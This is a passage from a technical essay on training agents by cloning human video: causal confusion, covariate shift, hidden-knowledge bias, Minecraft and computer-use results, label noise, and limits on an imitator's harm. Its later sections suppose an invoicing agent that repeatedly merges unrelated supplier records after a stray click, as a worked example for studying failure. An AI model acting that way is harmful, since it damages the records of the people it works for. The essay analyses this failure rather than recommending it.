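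Causal confusion is a flaw in what the policy has learned, while covariate shift is a change in the inputs it receives. Either can occur alone. The merge dialog is unfamiliar even to a policy that has learned the right cues for every recorded screen. The braking rule does little harm while a person drives and the policy only predicts their actions. It fails once the policy drives, because the light then depends on the policy's decisions instead of the driver's.

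The misleading cue is often the previous action, which a policy can infer from several past frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. Speed can mislead a policy in a similar way. *MOON* (2026) describes an earlier driving policy that received its own speed and learned that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. Hiding the cue may not help. The flight controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its last velocity command, and when its developers withheld the command, it relied on the measured velocity instead.

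### Tests with an added cue

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy received the previous action, as an extra number in the control tasks and as a symbol drawn on the screen in the Atari games. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, and the game screen was left unaltered. Both versions used the same demonstrations and the same kind of network.

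All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the cue approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, policies with the cue had a lower held-out loss but earned less reward than those without it.

The researchers planted the cue in these tests, but they also cite a driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* where the cue was already present in ordinary data. Adding the car's past positions to the input lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834 on held-out recordings. But in rollouts, the average distance driven fell from 269 to 145, and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although the number varied widely between runs.

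To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and favored those that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs. In another version, an expert labeled the situations where the subsets disagreed most. This version took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands to reach similar rewards on one task, but it did not work on the Atari games. Neither version can work from recordings alone, because the first needs scored trial runs and the second needs an expert to label situations.

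### A dispute over the diagnosis

Spencer and colleagues argue that these failures are ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its later inputs. In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences both an input and the outcome, and it causes trouble mainly when it is hidden. Spencer and colleagues found no hidden factor in the tests by de Haan and colleagues. With unlimited recordings that include every combination of cues, such as drivers braking for pedestrians while the light is off, ordinary cloning would learn the right rule.

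On this account, the cause is too little data or a model that cannot represent the expert. The remaining errors concentrate in the few steps where the action changes, and feedback spreads them through the rollout. Spencer and colleagues report that plain cloning worked reasonably well when they repeated the earlier experiments with stronger optimization and different kinds of models.

The two groups disagree less than their terminology suggests. De Haan and colleagues also say that a wrong cue causes failures through a shift in the inputs. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. The practical question is when more recordings would help, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes to answer it.

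| Regime | Can the model match the demonstrator? | Do the demonstrations cover the situations the policy reaches? | Bound on the clone's extra cost | Effect of more recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero as ε does | Solve the problem |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | The smaller of CuTε and T²ε | Help until ε reaches the model's limit |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | Help until ε reaches the model's limit, but errors still compound |

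C is again the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the policy reaches a situation to how often the expert does, and u is recoverability. For the ten-minute invoicing run with ε = 0.001, u = 30 and C = 5, the Goldilocks bound is 5 × 30 × 18,000 × 0.001 = 2,700, or 15% of the steps. Spencer and colleagues' reweighting method would lower this to 540 if its estimates were exact and the reweighted error were also 0.001. In the hard regime, some situations have no demonstrations to reweight, so the policy needs labels from an expert, and its mistakes must be recoverable.

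The brake light example falls in the easy regime if the network can recognize pedestrians. Learning the right rule may still take a lot of driving data, since only one step in 600 shows the driver starting to brake. A developer can also change the loss so that copying the last action reduces it less. In *Game-TARS* (2025), a game-playing model trained with the ordinary loss predicted 59% of actions correctly, while a model trained with a loss that discouraged repetition predicted 47%. But on actions that differed from the previous one, the second model was right 39% of the time, far more often than the first, and it also played better.

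Neither account explains everything. The navigation agent in *MOON* did worse after a wrong turn if it kept its earlier camera frames. Most of this harm remained when the researchers replaced those frames with copies of the current one or with noise, so the agent can't have been relying only on what the old frames showed.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They note that each case has needed its own fix, apart from the laborious option of asking an expert during training. They train a small network to correct a large robot model, using human takeovers. The training target is the human's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and learn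 the human's whole action from scratch.

Guo and colleagues prove that training is then equivalent to cloning the human, and conclude that no amount of data removes the shortcut. But with enough data and a large enough network, a clone of the human would do the task well. The damage comes from training a small network to do the whole task from a handful of takeovers, which fits Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

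### When a guess becomes evidence

More data cannot solve the problem if the demonstrator knew something that the recordings do not show. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what happens when a model predicts a sequence of actions and observations and then acts on its own predictions. The model can treat its own guess as evidence of the demonstrator's hidden knowledge. The paper calls this error self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. A variant with two doors shows how the error affects later actions.

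Suppose one of two doors is safe, with each equally likely. A guide knows which door is safe but walks up to the wrong one by mistake 5% of the time. Each door has a warning lamp that the guide can see only from close up. The lamp is lit with probability 0.8 if the door is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe. The guide then opens the safe door, switching doors first if necessary. The recordings show the guide's movements and the lamp, but not what the guide knows.

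A policy cloned from these recordings picks the first door at random, because the guide went left and right equally often. Say it goes left and finds the lamp lit. In the recordings, the probability that the left door was safe in this situation is

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

The guide therefore usually opened the left door despite the lamp, and a policy that chooses the likeliest action will do the same. But the policy went left by chance, so its choice of door carries no information about which one is safe. The correct probability is

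0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The second calculation treats going left as an intervention, which means an action set from outside the process that produced the recordings. In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The do(a) in the second line marks the action as an intervention. The two lines differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which measures how strongly the demonstrator's action depended on the hidden fact. This factor belongs in a prediction about the guide, but not in a decision by a policy that lacks the guide's knowledge. The policy can still learn from the consequences of its action, such as the state of the lamp.

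| Rule for the final choice | Correct predictions of the guide's choice | Safe outcomes when the policy acts |
|---|---|---|
| Count the first move as evidence | 95% | 50% |
| Treat the first move as an intervention | 80% | 80% |

Under the first rule, the policy always opens the door it walked up to, whatever the lamp shows. This rule predicts the guide better, so it would score higher on held-out recordings, although it is no safer than guessing. More recordings would only confirm the 83% figure, which is correct for the guide.

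A less reliable guide would produce a better clone. If the guide walked up to the wrong door more than 20% of the time, the lamp would be stronger evidence than the first move in the recordings, and the policy would learn to follow the lamp. Its rate of safe outcomes would jump from 50% to 80% at that threshold.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similar jumps in a simulated choice between five slot machines, where the expert knew which one was best. In some settings, the clone picked a machine at random and was still repeating that choice after 2,000 rounds, so it chose the best machine one time in five. A slight change in the expert's error rate or the noise in the feedback could make the clone match the expert. A learner that treated its own choices as interventions matched the expert in every setting where the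 feedback carried any information.

They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. Giving the policies the last five steps of history made cloning worse, although a policy needs history to work out the target. With DAgger, history caused no sharp decline.

DAgger helps here because, if the policy walks to the unsafe door, the guide labels switching doors as the correct action. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar training scheme and note that, without such labels, the bias remains regardless of model size or amount of data. They leave open how to remove the bias using recordings alone. If the policy picks a different door than the guide did in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer applies, and a recording that starts with the policy's choice may come from a case where that door was the safe one.

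Swamy and colleagues prove that practice in the environment can be enough without an expert to ask, provided that the policy can eventually work out the hidden fact from its history and that early mistakes are recoverable.

### What the camera leaves out

Video of people at work omits much of what guided them. A screen recording doesn't show the phone call a clerk has just taken or the clerk's memory of paying an invoice last week. It shows what the clerk is trying to do only through the actions that follow. An inverse dynamics model can recover the clerk's key presses from the recording, but not the reasons for them.

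Extra coverage could even make a policy more dangerous. Suppose a developer adds recordings in which clerks open the merge dialog 100 times. In 98 cases, the clerk knew that two supplier records were duplicates and merged them. In the other two, the clerk opened the dialog by accident and closed it. A policy that opens the dialog through a stray click could then merge the records with about 98% probability, because in the recordings an open dialog nearly always meant that the clerk had a reason to merge.

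The screen may contain enough information to prevent this. If the recorded clerks merged only suppliers with similar names, two very different names would be strong evidence against a merge. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible when observations reveal most of what the demonstrator knew. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an example from driving. Human drivers react to car horns, which a camera does not record, but a policy with a full view of the surrounding cars may not need the sound.

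In other cases, a policy does better by ignoring something it can see. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a simulated highway task, based on drone recordings, in which hidden weather conditions affected both the outcome and a neighboring car's braking. An imitator that used only the speed of the car in front matched the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly. The researchers determined which input to ignore from a diagram of causes and effects, which nobody has for millions of hours of internet video.

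Developers can also record some of the missing information. *GABRIL* (2025) reduces a policy's reliance on irrelevant parts of the image by using data on where the demonstrator was looking. Collecting this data requires an eye tracker, so this is an option for hired demonstrators but not for existing video.

### Does scale help?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, found that larger models trained on more data usually respond more to what is on the screen. They began with a small version of the brake-light problem, training a network on examples of perfect driving. Its inputs were whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake had been on at the previous step (the brake light), and three random numbers. They then compared the network's probability of braking when there was an obstacle and the light was off with its probability of braking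 when the light was on and there was no obstacle.

A linear network made no progress toward the right rule, although a linear rule can solve the task. Every network with nonlinear layers came close to the right rule, and deeper ones did so faster. All the networks were trained on the same examples, so the choice of network alone can determine which cue a policy learns.

The main experiments used about 7,000 hours of human play from a wide range of 3D video games. Yue and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 6% to 100% of this data. The models received their own previous actions as input because this made their play look more human. To measure how much a model relied on the screen, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the action history unchanged. The more the model's predictions changed, the higher its score.

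Scores generally rose with model size and with the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. They also kept rising during training after the models had begun to overfit, so a high score does not guarantee good predictions. Results in play were less regular. In a simple shooting game, the largest model landed 37 more hits than it took, compared with 24 more for the smallest. In a driving game, average lap times were 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds, from the smallest model to the largest.

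The score measures whether a model responds to the picture, but not whether it responds to the right part. A policy that relied on a dashboard brake light would score well. The small test checks for the right cue, but it gives the network all the information the demonstrator used. The results are therefore good evidence that scale helps in the easy regime, but little evidence about hidden information.

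Yue and colleagues did supply some missing intentions by also training their game-playing models on written instructions. They used a commercial model to generate these from the recordings, as instructions that could have guided the player. In one maze in the game *Quake*, a player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without an instruction, the models consistently failed to press all three. The instruction "press the red button" raised their success rate substantially. This method can recover an intention only if something in the footage reveals it.

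Larger models may also infer more of a demonstrator's knowledge from details on the screen, leaving less of it hidden. But if the screen contains no trace of that knowledge, as with the guide and the two doors, fitting the recordings better only brings the model closer to the misleading 83%.

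## What policies trained on human video do when they run

A policy can learn a great deal from video of people at work, despite what the video leaves out. Useful tests of how well the policy then performs on its own would measure how long a rollout stays competent, what the policy does after a disturbance or its own mistake, and how it performs in games, software or rooms that were not in its training data. Researchers have measured the first of these far more thoroughly than the other two.

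### An hour of Minecraft

Baker and colleagues produced the first large-scale results in 2022. They cloned a policy from about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video with inferred actions, then ran it 2,500 times for an hour each. Every rollout began in a fresh world with no tools or materials and lasted 72,000 steps, at 20 actions a second.

The policy chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals, killed zombies and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It did much worse when it had to complete several stages in order. To make a crafting table, a player collects logs, turns them into planks and assembles the planks in a menu, which takes a proficient person about 50 seconds, or 970 actions. Paid players averaged 5.44 tables in an hour and the policy averaged 0.19, so at most 19% of its hour-long rollouts produced a table.

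Compounding error isn't the only possible reason for the shortfall. The policy had no instruction to craft anything, and Standard Intelligence puts its memory at six seconds of play. Baker and colleagues continued the cloning, without expert corrections, on recordings of paid players who had ten minutes to build a simple house. The policy then made 213 times as many tables and began to make wooden and stone tools. Web videos show players doing many things besides crafting, so much of the original shortfall may have come from the policy attempting other things.

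Prediction error was again an unreliable predictor of how well the policy performed when run. The policy's loss on held-out recordings of paid players began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the training data, but its results in rollouts did not get worse. Rollout results leveled off a third of the way through training, though later versions were still better starting points for further training.

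Reinforcement learning made the policy much more capable. The policy was trained over about 1.3 million ten-minute games, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Afterwards it collected diamonds in almost 20% of games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 15% and 12% for people with the same goal. But when reinforcement learning started from the original clone, the policy never learned to smelt iron, probably because the clone so rarely did this by chance. Reinforcement learning succeeded only after an intermediate round of cloning on videos of the early game.

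### Practice inside a learned world model

Practice lets a policy learn from its own mistakes, but an agent practicing in a firm's real accounting system could merge a great many suppliers. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, moved the practice into a world model, a network that predicts the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by Baker and colleagues' paid players, with logged actions. Its training had three phases:

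1. Train the world model on the recordings.
2. Clone a policy from the recordings, and train a reward predictor to recognize when a player has completed a task, such as collecting a log.
3. Let the policy act inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. Strengthen the actions that lead to predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy.

Hafner and colleagues then tested several agents in the real game across 1,000 hour-long episodes. The final goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

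| Agent | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' policy | Cloning from web video, then from videos of the early game | Sticks in 53% of episodes |
| Policy built on Gemma 3, a model of images and text | Cloning from paid players | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | World model, cloning from paid players, then practice in the world model | Stone pickaxe in over 90%, iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |

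These agents differ in several ways besides practice. For example, Dreamer 4 followed a sequence of prompts from one task to the next, while Baker and colleagues' policy had no prompts. Comparing Dreamer 4's policy before and after the practice phase better isolates the effect of practice. Practice made the policy succeed more often and reach each item sooner, with larger improvements on harder items.

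Compounding error would produce this pattern, since harder items take longer rollouts. But rewards could also produce it, even in a policy that never strayed from familiar situations, because they reinforce whatever gets to a diamond fastest. The experiment shows that practice improves a cloned policy, but not how much of the gain comes from learning to recover.

A policy that practices in a flawed world model can also learn from events that would never happen in the game. Hafner and colleagues tested world models by having a person play inside them and try to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's world model and 5 in the best earlier one, where large structures appeared by themselves after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model still had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes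 changed for no reason.

### General computer use

Standard Intelligence's FDM-1, released in February 2026, was trained on far more video than the Minecraft policies, though on only part of the company's 11 million hours. It can take in an hour and 40 minutes of screen video at once, which removes the six-second limit on memory, but the company gives no success rates for tasks that long.

The company's test system for FDM-1 runs over a million rollouts an hour on 80,000 virtual machines, so the average rollout can last no longer than about five minutes. Published demonstrations show the model shaping a gear in the design program Blender, finding a bug in a mock banking app, and steering a real car around a block in San Francisco after training on less than an hour of driving data. These demonstrations don't show how often the model fails.

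For the gear demonstration, the company used virtual machines that it can copy in the middle of a task. It could have tried many continuations from one point and kept the best, so the demonstration may not show a single unbroken attempt.

### After a mistake or a disturbance

The reports on these Minecraft agents and FDM-1 describe no test in which researchers started the policy from a mistake and recorded what it did next. Their long rollouts surely contain many mistakes, but average scores do not show how the policy responded to them. An average of 0.19 crafting tables could come from a policy that recovers from most mistakes but seldom tries to craft, or from one that often opens the crafting menu and gets stuck there.

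The company behind FDM-1 did consider one kind of disturbance, network delay. The model learned from recordings without any and, in the company's words, "has never seen lag before". Suppose the agent is moving the cursor toward "Save", but each frame arrives a tenth of a second late. At 30 frames a second, the cursor it sees is three frames behind. The agent may keep moving when it should stop, then see that it has overshot and correct too far in the other direction. The delay doesn't change which action is correct for the cursor's true position, but the frames no longer show that position.

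Standard Intelligence dealt with this by cutting the time from screen capture to action to 11 milliseconds, a third of one frame. To do so, it put the model's processors in the same region as the virtual machines and wrote its own software for device input. The company does not report how much worse the model does with more lag.

The game-playing policy in *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, avoids the problem in a different way. The researchers paused each game while the policy chose its actions, and left real-time play to future work. A commercial game or a remote desktop would keep running while the policy chose.

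Because the virtual machines can be copied, researchers could test recovery directly. They could open the merge dialog, save the machine's state, start a thousand rollouts from it, and count how many close the dialog, merge the suppliers or type into the search box. They could then compare those counts with what a hundred clerks do from the same screen.

### Games and software missing from the data

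NitroGen learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. Its developers chose videos that show a small picture of the player's controller, which lights up with each button press, so they did not need an inverse dynamics model. A network read the buttons from this picture with 96% accuracy and accounted for 84% of the variance in joystick position. The developers then hid the picture from the policy, which could otherwise have copied the player's actions from it (a form of causal confusion).

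Without further training, the policy had some success in games of several styles, on tasks that took from a few seconds to a few minutes. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference in success rate between games with fixed levels, which the policy could have memorized, and games that generate new levels for every attempt. This suggests the policy can handle new arrangements of familiar elements. But each game had only 15 rollouts, five on each of three tasks. With that few, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the test could detect only large differences. The training data may also have included these games.

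For a stricter test, the researchers withheld one game at a time from the training data. They trained the policy further on a limited amount of play from the withheld game and compared it with a new network trained on that play alone. The broad training raised success by an average of 10% in one game and 25% in the other. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. With 30 hours of play from the second game, the gain was 52% in combat, 25% in navigation, and only 5% in tasks that depended on the game's own rules.

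Common skills therefore carried over much better than knowledge of how a particular game works. The researchers do not report how the policy performed in a withheld game before the extra training, so the experiment does not show how it performs in a new game without that training.

FDM-1's driving test has a similar gap because it measures agreement with recorded driving, not how well the car drove. The company reports that the model began with 50% accuracy at predicting whether a driver would press left, press right or do nothing, well above a version without the video training. It reports no test on software absent from the training videos.

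Hafner and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, although it tested a world model, not a policy. Minecraft has an ordinary world of forests and oceans and two others that look very different, the Nether and the End. The researchers trained the model on video of all three but supplied actions only for the ordinary world, then measured how accurately it predicted the effects of actions in the other two. On two measures of image similarity, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a full set of actions would have brought. A model that had seen no video of the Nether did poorly there. So unlabeled video of an unfamiliar place can make up for most of the missing actions, but actions from elsewhere are not enough without that video.

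### Label errors where the footage is unusual

A policy cloned from video can suffer from a second covariate shift before it runs. The inverse dynamics model learns from recordings of hired workers who log their actions, then labels video from the internet. The workers mostly do ordinary things on a few kinds of machine, while people on the internet use unfamiliar programs, odd settings and old versions. The labels are likely to be worst where the internet video differs most from the workers' recordings.

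An inverse dynamics model's average accuracy can hide frequent errors on rare frames. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary frames and half of unusual ones, and one frame in a hundred is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 94.55%, only 0.45 percentage points lower than on ordinary frames. If accidents and recoveries are among the unusual frames, half of the examples that could teach a policy to recover are labeled with the wrong action.

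The pattern of labeling errors also matters. Suppose a clerk closes a dialog with the Escape key. If the model labels this correctly 60% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many other keys, a policy that picks the most likely action will still press Escape. If the model consistently labels it as a click on the highlighted button, the policy will learn to click there, and training on more video will only make it more confident in that action.

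Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, measured how well labeling carries over to new games. They trained one inverse dynamics model, the Generalist-IDM, on human play from many games. On six games from its training set, it identified between 61% and 86% of key presses. (These figures may not be comparable with Baker and colleagues' 90.6%, because this model predicts individual events and skips the moments when nothing happens.)

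The model was then tested on two games that were not in its training set. In the shooting game *Battlefield 6*, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 62% for a model trained specifically for that game. In the two-dimensional game *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, its accuracy was 28%, although a model trained for that game reached only 12%. Some of the drop may therefore be because the games are hard to label, not just because they are unfamiliar.

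In *Battlefield 6*, the model followed the pattern of mouse movements about as well as the specialist did, but it consistently got their size wrong by a factor of more than three, probably because the mouse sensitivity was different. When the researchers first gave it a short stretch of play with the true actions, the error in size fell to 7% or less, but key-press accuracy rose only to 53%. This method needs a record of the player's actions, which researchers can get from a hired player but not from a stranger's video.

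Choi and colleagues used the model to label 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube, then tested whether this extra data helped a network that they later trained to control robots. The comparison network had learned only from 259 hours of human recordings with true actions.

| Test | No game data | True actions only | True and inferred actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated object handling (Libero) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
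| Longest Libero tasks | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Simulated navigation (CANVAS) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm moving a cube | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The inferred labels made object handling worse and navigation better. The researchers suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation depends more on planning and benefits from variety. This is plausible, but the extra videos also changed the mix of games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. The result for the real arm comes from 30 rollouts per network, too few to detect a modest difference.

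Standard Intelligence trained some versions of its model on true actions from contractors and others on inferred actions, then ran each version 5,000 times on every test at several points in training. With inferred actions, the model became better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus and buttons. It also improved at typing and verbal tasks, but more slowly than with true actions. The company attributes the slower improvement to noise in the inferred labels.

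Typing tolerates less of this noise than cursor movement does, because one wrong character spoils a word, while a cursor that lands a few pixels off can still hit the button. An earlier way of training the inverse dynamics model made typos in the labels "extremely common". The curve for true actions ends early because the contractor data ran out and training began to repeat it, so the test doesn't show which kind of label would work better with equal amounts of data.

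Neither group reports label accuracy separately for rare events such as accidents and corrections. The *Battlefield 6* results show that accuracy falls in a new game. It plausibly falls in the same way for unusual moments within familiar software, but these experiments do not test that.

### Acting on a generated future

Some robot policies first generate a video of the task going well, then use an inverse dynamics model to infer which actions would make it happen. The inverse dynamics model is therefore part of the policy instead of a tool for labeling its training data. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2026) presents such a policy. It combines a large video generator, trained on internet video, with a smaller network, the action decoder, that turns the generator's internal representation of the future into arm movements.

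In one experiment, the decoder received the true future, taken from a video of an expert completing the task, and the robot succeeded almost every time. It succeeded less often with the generator's own predictions, so most of the failures evidently came from the predicted video rather than the decoder.

Sharper video led to worse actions on average. The generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a clear video remains, and the decoder can read the generator's internal state at any stage. Across four simulated tasks, the best single setting was to read it after one pass over pure noise, before any video was visible, which gave an average success rate of 46.9%. Choosing the best stage separately for each task raised this to 56.3%, but that figure is probably higher than new trials would give, because the stages were chosen using the same results.

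Pai and colleagues suggest that fully denoised generated videos contain small flaws absent from the real videos used to train the decoder, which would be a covariate shift inside the policy. Leaving some noise in the video hides these flaws. This can't be the whole explanation, because the decoder was also less accurate with clean recordings of what actually happened next than with the same recordings at a moderate level of noise.

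On a real robot with two arms and human-like hands, the policy scored 72% and 93% on two tasks, compared with 43% and 74% for the best alternative, which had extra cameras on the wrists. The decoders learned from only about two hours of demonstrations per task. All these tests used one fixed view of the workspace, so they do not measure how the policy would perform in an unfamiliar room.

### How generated video drifts

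Errors can compound in a video generator much as they do in a cloned policy. Many generators predict each new frame from the frames before it. Those earlier frames usually come from real video during training, but from the generator itself when it is in use. Researchers on sequence models call this mismatch exposure bias. If one frame is slightly too blurry, the next prediction starts from an image unlike those in training and may be blurrier still. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) describes small flaws growing until the whole video collapses. *Next Forcing* (2026) notes the same mismatch in models that predict both video and actions.

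A common remedy is to add noise to the earlier frames during training, so that the generator learns to work from imperfect ones. Dreamer 4's world model trains in this way, and when it runs, it adds a little noise to its own past frames to cover small flaws. Hafner and colleagues also had it predict the clean frame directly instead of the change needed to reach it, because errors in fine detail accumulated with the usual method. On a measure of how far 20-second generated videos differ from real ones, the complete model scored 57 with this choice and 124 without it. (Lower is better.)

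Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, argue that random noise is still a poor substitute for the generator's actual mistakes. Their method trains the generator on its own output:

1. The generator produces a complete video, with each frame based on the frames it has already made.
2. A loss compares a batch of these videos with real ones, or with what a strong existing generator regards as realistic.
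3. Training adjusts the generator so that its complete videos become more realistic, and the process repeats.

As in DAgger, the training inputs come from the learner's own rollouts and change as the learner improves. But in DAgger, a clerk can look at the merge dialog and say which action comes next, whereas no real video shows the correct frame to follow a flawed one, because no real video contains the flaw. Huang and colleagues therefore judge the video as a whole instead of supplying a right answer for each step.

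A corresponding method for policies could reward rollouts that look like human ones overall, but the policy would have to act in the real program, or a good simulation of it, to produce them. A video generator's rollouts are the videos it outputs, so it can produce as many as training requires without risk.

The method reduces drift but does not eliminate it. According to *Rolling Forcing* (2025), severe errors still accumulate once a video runs past the length used in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that colors shift and images blur even when training removes the mismatch, so exposure bias is not the only cause. *Clean Forcing* (2026) leaves the original generator unchanged, measures how the generator's prediction differs between a clean history and a drifted one, and learns to correct for the difference.

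How much drift matters to a policy depends on how it uses the video. Pai and colleagues' robot makes a new plan from fresh camera images every few seconds, so flaws in one plan do not carry over into the next, although an object the robot has placed badly stays where it is. In Dreamer 4, the policy practices entirely in generated video. If the world model drifts after an unusual action, the policy may learn a recovery that works only in the drifted video.

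### What a success rate leaves out

Nearly all of these results are counts of completed tasks or collected items. They show that policies trained on human video can be useful, sometimes for thousands of steps, but give little information about whether the policies behaved like people, especially when they failed.

A policy can score higher on a count of items made while behaving less like a person. If the 213-fold increase in crafting tables applies to the original average of 0.19, Baker and colleagues' improved policy made about 40 tables an hour, over seven times as many as the paid players. A player normally needs only a few, since a table can be used repeatedly. The policy had learned from recordings of people who had just started building a house, and it may have kept returning to that stage.

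Developers also remove some human behavior on purpose. Magne and colleagues found that their policy was idle too often when trained on all the footage, so they discarded stretches in which the player was inactive for more than half the time, leaving 55% of the footage. This probably made the policy better at games, but it also removed many examples of people waiting, reading or thinking, as a clerk is likely to do before touching anything in an unfamiliar dialog.

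A test of task success records the same result for different kinds of failure, so telling them apart would need another measurement. Suppose two agents fail to finish a batch of invoices. One stops at a confusing entry and leaves it open, as a careful clerk might. The other opens the merge dialog by accident and combines suppliers until time runs out.

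## What a bound on an imitator can promise

An agent that keeps combining suppliers until time runs out may make only clicks that clerks make every day, so whether its behavior counts as bounded depends on what the bound covers.

| What has a limit | Meaning | How the invoicing agent could exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | A person might take each action | It presses 40 keys at once |
| Whole sequences | A person might produce the entire run | It merges 300 pairs of unrelated suppliers in a row |
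| Ability | The agent is no better than the people it copies | It works for a year without a typing error |
| Harm | The damage stays below some level | It merges the firm's two largest suppliers once, as a tired clerk might |

A bound on whole sequences implies a bound on single actions, because every action in a sequence that a person might produce is one that a person might take. The reverse is false. Suppose a clerk mistypes 1% of digits, independently each time. The recordings then contain thousands of mistyped digits, so a policy that mistypes one has done nothing unusual. A check applied to each key press separately would also accept ten mistyped digits in a row, although a clerk would produce them with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰.

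The exact sequence is too strict a test because any particular run of 18,000 actions is extremely improbable, including every run in the recordings. A useful bound therefore covers a kind of run, such as one with ten slips in a row or one in which the imitator merges unrelated suppliers.

An imitator can outperform the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games. Networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose the most likely move. Different players make different blunders, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's choice. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers found that the effect depends on diverse data.

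They also proved that a policy can't beat its best teacher if it chooses each move exactly as often as its teachers do and each teacher is equally likely to have supplied any given example. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the second condition, since people tend to write more about what they know. A model that follows lawyers on law and cryptographers on cryptography can outperform both overall. If the invoicing agent always chose the most likely key, it would avoid most typing errors, making it more reliable than any clerk but its runs less like a clerk's.

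Imitating people closely does not limit harm either. A perfect copy of a clerk would merge the wrong supplier records as often as the clerk does. A thousand copies would make a thousand times as many such mistakes, and many could happen on the same day, because identical copies tend to respond alike to the same confusing screen.

### Human-like actions, errors and aims

"Human-like" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe how an agent does a task, how it makes and handles mistakes, or what its behavior tends to cause.

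Agents can resemble people in one of these respects but not another. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of people and AI agents doing the same computer tasks. The agents were more like people in their methods, such as searching or editing, than in their individual inputs. But they did less correcting, help-seeking and recovering than people. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing rhythm, such as people's tendency to press the next key before releasing the last one, is a strong signal for telling people from browsing agents.

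*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found no consistent gap in text-terminal tasks. The agent's routes were about as similar to people's routes as those were to each other, but the agent used a different mix of keys and varied less between runs. None of these studies isolates the effect of cloning from video, so they are weak evidence about how a pure clone would behave.

Aims are harder to compare because recordings do not show them directly. One clerk merges two supplier records to remove a duplicate, and another does it to hide payments to a fake company. The key presses could be identical. A policy that copied either clerk would act like a human, but the difference in aims could matter in a new situation, such as when an auditor asks for the original records.

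### How closeness to people limits a rare event

The squared Hellinger distance D² between the policy's runs and people's gives an exact limit on how often the policy can do something that people rarely do. Let E be any event that a record of the run would reveal, such as a merge of unrelated suppliers. E has probability p when people act and q when the policy acts. As before, P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of a complete trajectory τ under people and under the policy.

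1. D² is the sum of (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² over all trajectories. No term is negative, so the sum over only the trajectories in E is at most D².
2. Expanding the square turns this smaller sum into p + q − 2Σ√(P(τ)Q(τ)).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ√(P(τ)Q(τ)) over E is at most √(pq). The smaller sum is therefore at least p + q − 2√(pq), which equals (√q − √p)².
4. It follows that (√q − √p)² ≤ D², and therefore

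q ≤ (√p + D)²

The table applies this to 10,000 sessions.

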